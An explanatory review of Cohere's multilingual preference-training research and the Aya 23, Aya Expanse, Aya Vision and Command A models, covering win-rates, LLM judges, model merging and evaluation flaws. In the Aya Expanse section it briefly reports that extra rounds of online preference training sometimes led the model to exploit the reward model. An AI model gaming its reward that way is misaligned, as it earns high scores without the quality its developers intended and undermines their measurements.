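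Aya 23 had most of its lead over other companies' models before preference training. The original model already won 62.1% of comparisons against Gemma, 66.6% against Llama 3 and 69.0% against Mistral, and RLOO added between 6 and 9 percentage points. The other models' developers did not claim support for all 23 languages, and some of the results are lopsided, with the RLOO model beating Mistral's in 97% of Greek comparisons. In English it lost to both Llama 3 (37.5% wins, 59.0% losses) and Mistral (36.5% wins, 57.5% losses), according to the language-by-language results in Dang and colleagues' preprint.

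The comparison with Aya 23 itself is a better measure of the training's effect. The largest RLOO model won more often than it lost in all 23 languages, by margins from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. The DPO model trained on the same prompts lost more often than it won in Spanish. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second judge, the RLOO model still came out ahead, with 49.9% wins and 37.1% losses.

So preference training can work in many languages at once, and Okapi's failure was not a general limit of the method. It is unclear what fixed the problem, because the new study used a different base model, data and training methods from Okapi's, and it trained on all the languages together. It also did not test the team's suspicion directly by training on fully translated preferences. RLOO's success without the prepared pairs suggests that avoiding translated preferences was only part of the solution,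 and perhaps a small part.

The evidence also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and a proprietary reward model, which limits how far other researchers can check it. The reward model agreed with GPT-4-Turbo in 87.3% of cases on average, but that test used responses from Command and Command R+. One response was usually a translation, so the difference in quality may have been obvious. Agreement could be lower on the pairs that RLOO produces, which are closer in quality.

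### Later studies of reinforcement learning across languages

Newer studies have tested transfer on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and logic puzzles. They mostly use GRPO, an online method similar to RLOO. Because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, they avoid the problems of reward models and LLM judges, but they don't show whether people would prefer the responses.

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, trained nine models in 11 languages, one language at a time and all together. It found strong transfer between well-resourced languages. On the kinds of puzzle used in training, French-only training raised French scores by 25.6 points, and Spanish-only training raised them by 24.6. Transfer to Swahili was much weaker. Swahili-only training raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the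 next-best language, raised them by 20.5. Training on all 11 languages, including Swahili, raised them by only 20.7, probably because each language got a small share of the training. Neither Swahili nor Telugu is among Aya 23's languages, so Dang's study could not have detected this weakness.

Dobler and colleagues also found serious damage that an average could hide. After training in Swahili or Telugu, some Qwen3 models got much worse at unfamiliar puzzles with English content, while their scores in the training language held up. On hard maths, the standard Qwen3-4B model lost an average of 16 points in its training language and 21 points in others. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this loss. The researchers left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they say including it might have reduced the damage. Dang's team kept that penalty, which may be one reason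 its benchmark scores barely changed.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model tends to drift into whichever language gives it the most correct answers, usually English. *AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) counters this by multiplying the reward for a correct answer when the working is in the user's language. The multiplier grows from 1.2 to 3 during training, so the model can try several languages early on but is later rewarded more strongly for using the user's.

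They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems in five languages, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the share of problems solved within four attempts by 7.6 points in the training languages and by 7.2 points in the others. This resembles Dang's result with five languages, although the model, task and reward were different. Ordinary GRPO gave a smaller gain of 5.3 points in the other languages, where it also made the model use the user's language slightly less.

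### Does speaking a language bring its speakers' values?

These gains don't show that a model shares the outlook of a language's speakers. In their main test, Dang and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to prefer answers that were in the right language, fulfilled the request, made sense and were grammatical. The test set deliberately left out instructions with cultural or geographic references, which makes it easier to compare languages fairly but removes the questions on which their speakers are most likely to disagree. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the training prompts may also have a Western slant, because ShareGPT draws heavily on users in Western countries. The study therefore measures helpfulness in many languages, while GPO's English-language survey experiments come closer to measuring agreement with a group's values.

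Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, directly tested the connection between language ability and values. In Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, they asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying a group of random people about topics such as work, family and religion. The prompts didn't name a country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the model should give. The researchers compared the share of imagined answers in favour of each position with real answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

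Gemma models with better language skills matched the surveys more closely in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched less well. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch, but none were closer to American values in Portuguese. The trends are tentative because each family had only three models, but they show that better language skills don't reliably bring closer agreement with the surveys.

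The best predictor of a close match was how consistently a model answered when asked about the same topic again. This is partly statistical, because answers that vary at random can't match any population well. The highest correlation with the surveys was only about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A model's knowledge of a culture is easier to test than its agreement with that culture's values, and fluency in the language is a poor guide to both. For *MSQA*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 factual questions from local sources in 11 languages. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly, and GPT-5.5 came second with 55.1%. The scores are low partly because the researchers reviewed questions that earlier models answered too easily and replaced some of them. But the models also ranked very differently than they did on SimpleQA, an English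 test of general facts. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture, likewise found that performance depended more on cultural knowledge than on knowledge of the language alone, and that longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing facts.

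## How did this research enter the Aya and Command A models?

Dang helped build Aya 23, on which he and his colleagues later tested multilingual preference training. Some of what they learned went into its successor, Aya Expanse, and Cohere used related techniques in Command A, a much larger model for businesses. Dang's part is clearest in Aya Expanse, because he is first author of that paper and one of many people listed on the Command A paper.

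### Aya 23: fewer languages, more depth

Cohere For AI's first Aya model, now known as Aya 101, more than doubled the number of languages covered by instruction fine-tuning, according to *Aya Model* (2024). Some of its training data came from people recruited for the purpose. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports that 2,997 collaborators from 119 countries helped produce 204,114 instructions with answers in 65 languages over eight months.

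Covering 101 languages had drawbacks. Few pre-trained models had been trained on that many, so the team had to start from mT5, which dated from 2020 and had fallen well behind newer models. A model also has a fixed number of weights, and the more languages share them, the worse it tends to perform in each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Aya 23*, instead limited coverage to the 23 languages in the pre-training data of Cohere's Command models, because models have trouble learning new languages after pre-training. They estimate that these languages reach about half the world's population, but acknowledge that the selection underrepresents Asia and Africa. Dang is listed second of 21 authors, but the three marked as first authors are Viraat Aryabumi, Ahmet Üstün and Sara Hooker, and the report doesn't list individual contributions.

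The team fine-tuned two pre-trained Command models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Most of the available examples, 55.7 million, came from templates that turn older language-processing datasets into instructions and answers. Another 1.1 million were translations, and 1.63 million were answers that Command R+ generated for translated prompts. Native speakers wrote only 55,000, or about 0.1% of the pool. The team trained the models on roughly 10.5 million samples and did no preference training.

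With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the 8B model won 82.4% of comparisons with Aya 101 across ten languages, 65.2% with Mistral 7B and 65.0% with Gemma 7B. It lost to Mistral 7B in English, 38.0% to 56.5%. The 35B model won 60.9% of its comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B but narrowly lost in English, French and Spanish, three of the five languages Mixtral officially supports.

Professional annotators who compared the 8B model with Aya 101 in five languages preferred the 8B model by 50.8% to 35.6%, a much smaller margin than GPT-4-Turbo's average of 83.4% to 12.8% in the same languages. In English, the annotators slightly preferred Aya 101 (44.0% to 43.0%), while GPT-4-Turbo preferred the 8B model by 82.0% to 10.5%. The annotators called more ties than GPT-4-Turbo did, and they saw an earlier version of Aya 23, which Aryabumi and colleagues expected the final version to outperform. Even so, the gap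 is a good reason not to treat an LLM judge's win rate as a forecast of what people would choose.

The new models also gave fewer harmful answers than Aya 101 to prompts designed to elicit harm, although they had not been trained specifically for safety in these languages. GPT-4 judged 84.0% of Aya 101's answers harmful, compared with still-high rates of 51.9% for the 8B model and 26.2% for the 35B model.

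### The Aya Expanse recipe

Cohere released Aya Expanse in October 2024 in two versions, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, covering the same 23 languages. Dang, Singh and colleagues described the models that December in *Aya Expanse* (2024). Dang is listed first of the paper's 45 authors and shares first authorship with Shivalika Singh, Daniel D'souza and Arash Ahmadian.

The recipe combines three lines of research from the two Cohere teams. Ayomide Odumakinde led the paper on data arbitrage, Aakanksha led the one on model merging, and Dang led the one on multilingual preference training.

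Developers often train a model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model, but no single teacher is best in all 23 languages. Data arbitrage addresses this by drawing on several teachers. The team trained a pool of models for different groups of languages and had every model in the pool answer each prompt. An internal reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the training example.

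In the first round of preference training, the team used DPO with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one, here the answer that scored 0.4, as the rejected response. In the earlier study by Dang and colleagues, the rejected response was usually a translation from English.

The next stage was online. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team ran DPO again on the new pairs. The team stopped after three rounds because further rounds added little and sometimes led the model to exploit the reward model. The earlier study found that online RLOO beat offline DPO. For Aya Expanse, offline training followed by online training worked better than either alone, so the team kept the online data but replaced RLOO with repeated DPO.

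Merging combines several trained models into one by averaging their weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ

Here θ₁ to θₖ are the weights of the separate models, and w₁ to wₖ are their shares in the merged model, which add up to 1. If two models are merged with equal shares, a weight that is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The merged model is no larger or slower than a single model.

Merging works best when the models are all good but differ from one another. The team trained each model on a different group of language families, keeping related languages together to preserve the cross-lingual transfer that a separate model for every language would have lost. They included English, Spanish and French in every group to make the merge more robust. They also tried three more elaborate merging methods but found plain weighted averaging the most consistent. The gains from merging were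 up to three times as large for the 32B model as for the 8B one.

The report tracks the 8B model's win-rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B after each stage:

| Model or stage | Win-rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 39.1% | |
| Fine-tuning on arbitrage data | 48.2% | +9.1 |
| Merging | 53.3% | +5.1 |
| Offline and online preference training | 60.4% | +7.1 |

(The text of the report puts the total gain at 20.3 points, but the figures add up to 21.3.)

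Preference training accounts for about a third of the improvement by this measure, but the split is rough. Aya Expanse started from a newer Command model than Aya 23 did, so some of the first 9.1 points may come from better pre-training. The team also merged models during each round of preference training, so the last 7.1 points include some of the effect of merging.

### What Aya Expanse beat, and what it didn't

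For the main test, the team created m-ArenaHard by translating the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, into the other 22 languages with Google Translate. GPT-4o then compared Aya Expanse's answers directly with each rival model's.

| Aya Expanse | Opponent | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% |
| 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% |
| 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.7% |
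| 32B | Mixtral 8x22B | 76.6% |
| 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% |
| 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.6% |
| 32B | Gemma 2 27B | 51.8% |

The 76.6% win rate came against a model that officially supports five of the 23 languages. The 54.0% against Llama 3.1 70B is more impressive because Llama has over twice as many parameters, although it officially supports only eight languages. The closest result was against Gemma 2 27B, which is smaller than Aya Expanse 32B and whose developers don't officially claim that it is multilingual. These averages cover 11,500 comparisons but only 500 different prompts, so leads of a few points are less reliable than they look.

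On Dolly, an older test set, the win rates reached 83.9% for the 8B model and 89.9% for the 32B model. Dang and colleagues attribute these higher figures to easier prompts and to training data from the same source as the test, which makes m-ArenaHard the better measure.

Aya Expanse did less well against its competitors on Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of academic knowledge. The 8B model scored 53.7%, compared with 62.6% for Gemma 2 9B and 62.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. It also scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, which it had beaten in 70.6% of comparisons. The 32B model scored 66.9%, while Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 75.0%. Aya Expanse seems to have been better at writing answers that GPT-4o rated highly than at answering academic questions correctly. A user may well want the better-written answer, but a win-rate doesn't show gaps in a model's knowledge.

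Aya Expanse 8B led its class in translation and in school maths, where it scored 67.0%, up from 36.6% for Aya 23. The maths lead is uncertain because Gemma 2 9B, which scored 59.6% in this test, scored 80.7% when Cohere evaluated it for the Command A report a few months later. Llama, Qwen and Ministral also scored higher in the second evaluation, which used different software to prompt the models and read their answers, and left out English. Cohere didn't retest Aya Expanse, so the reports don't show whether it would have kept its lead.

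### Problems with the win-rates

Cohere chose the opponents, translated the prompts and ran the comparisons itself. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) later examined this kind of evaluation critically, comparing the testing of multilingual models with the stricter practices of machine translation research. Its authors, who thank Dang for feedback, work at Cohere and Google, which makes Gemma, so the paper is not an outside audit. Two of them had also co-written the Aya Expanse report.

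To measure the effect of translation, they took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish. They translated each prompt into another language and back, then compared Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B on the original and translated versions. Most translations helped Aya Expanse in the comparison, perhaps because it was trained on so much translated text. In the paper's headline result, Aya Expanse's lead grew from 18 points on the original prompts to 32 on the translated ones.

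The 14-point rise matches the paper's result for prompts translated by Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family, but the average rise was 6 points with Meta's NLLB translator, 5 with Command A and only 2 with Google Translate, the tool used to translate m-ArenaHard. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that clumsy translation explains Aya Expanse's lead on that benchmark.

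Translation has another drawback that better software can't fix. The Turkish prompts in m-ArenaHard were originally written in English, so they don't show what Turkish speakers would ask, or how well a model would handle questions about Turkish law, schools or food. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend prompts written in the target language wherever possible. On translated exams, models can lose accuracy because of translation errors or flaws in the English originals, and Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues have tried to separate the two effects in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*.

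The average also hides large differences between languages and types of prompt. When Kreutzer and colleagues reran the comparison with Qwen 2.5 7B, Aya Expanse 8B led by 93 points in Hebrew and trailed by 21 in English. In Chinese, even 300 prompts were too few to establish a difference. Aya Expanse did better on short prompts, while Qwen did better on long ones and had a clear advantage in maths, machine learning and puzzles.

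The average also changed. Aya Expanse led by 49 points in the rerun, while in the original report it won 55.7% of comparisons. Both figures could be right only if more than a third of the original comparisons were ties. A difference in set-up is more likely, since the paper also shows that the judge, its instructions and the order of the answers can all change the result considerably.

Dang and colleagues had the same difficulty with judges. Aya Expanse 8B's win-rate against Gemma 2 9B was 9.3 points higher when they used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, as the judge instead of GPT-4o. That is more than any single stage of the recipe added. They cautiously reported the lower figures from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also agrees only weakly with people. Kreutzer and colleagues measured its agreement with users' votes in 18 languages other than English at 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.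 The other judges they tried scored between 0.20 and 0.26. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people often see little difference between two answers. Ties made up between 27% and 43% of the votes in each language.

### Aya Vision and Command A

In March 2025, Cohere's lab released Aya Vision, which answers questions about images in the same 23 languages. Dang co-wrote its technical report, with Saurabh Dash as first author. Training a model on images can damage its ability to handle plain text. The team used merging again to recover much of that ability, this time combining the image-trained model with the original text model.

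*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its 111-billion-parameter model of the same name, lists its contributors alphabetically, including Dang, without linking him to any component. It connects to his earlier work through its methods, citing *Aya Expanse* for data arbitrage and m-ArenaHard.

Cohere made six copies of a model that could follow instructions, and separate teams trained them to be experts in code, safety, maths, multilingual tasks, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved sources. Cohere then merged the experts, trained six new ones from the merged model with preference training or reinforcement learning, and merged those. Training the experts separately let each team choose its own data and methods. For example, the multilingual team used DPO, while the code team could reward programs that passed their tests.

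The developers set each expert's share in the merge by trial and error. Giving an expert a larger share usually improved the merged model in that expert's subject, but the damage to other subjects was harder to predict. To find experts that were hurting the rest, the developers made merges that left out one expert at a time. They also mixed some data from other subjects into each expert's training data. They concluded that keeping the experts compatible mattered more than making each one as good as possible. The merged model scored only 1.8% below the experts on average, with the largest losses in code.

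Merging doesn't ensure people will like the answers, so a final "polishing" phase alternated between offline and online preference training. The offline method trains a model both to improve on a first answer and to write first answers that need little improvement. The online method used two generated answers per prompt, as Dang's RLOO experiments had. This online method is mathematically equivalent to RLOO when all the answers come from the current model.

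Human annotators compared the model with GPT-4o before and after polishing. Its win rate, with ties counted as half, rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. The earlier version was internal, so other changes may have contributed to the gains. This is still better evidence than most in these reports because people judged the outputs.

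On m-ArenaHard, Command A won 78.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, 78.7% with Llama 3.1 405B, 65.9% with Mistral Large 2 and 53.4% with DeepSeek V3. In a smaller test in nine languages, annotators favoured Command A over both Llama models in all nine and over Mistral and DeepSeek in eight. Each language had only about 100 prompts, again translated from English, so chance could move any one result by about 10 points.

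As with Aya Expanse, Command A did less well on exams than in head-to-head comparisons. It had beaten Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B in nearly four-fifths of comparisons, but scored slightly below both on INCLUDE, which uses questions from local exams instead of translated ones. Command A scored 74.3%, Llama 3.3 70B 75.0% and Llama 3.1 405B 75.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 81.0%. Command A did much better at answering in the right variety of a language. In a test of Egyptian, Saudi, Syrian and Moroccan Arabic, it scored 24.2 with Arabic prompts, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 19.3 and GPT-4o at 15.8.

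### Where the models stand now

The 2024 rankings are out of date because newer versions have replaced the Gemma and Qwen models that Aya Expanse competed with. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which surveys open models that handle Portuguese, reports that Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages and Qwen3 covers 119. It also reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rivals Qwen 2.5 72B on several tasks. Qwen 2.5 72B is more than twice the size of the Qwen model that Aya Expanse 32B narrowly beat. Qwen3's licence permits commercial use, whereas Cohere released Command A's weights for non-commercial use only.

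Aya 23 cut the number of languages from 101 to 23 to gain quality, but Cohere's lab has since broadened its coverage again with a smaller model. Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, covers about 70 languages, with versions adapted to different regions. It has 3.35 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smaller Aya 23 model, and can run on modest hardware.
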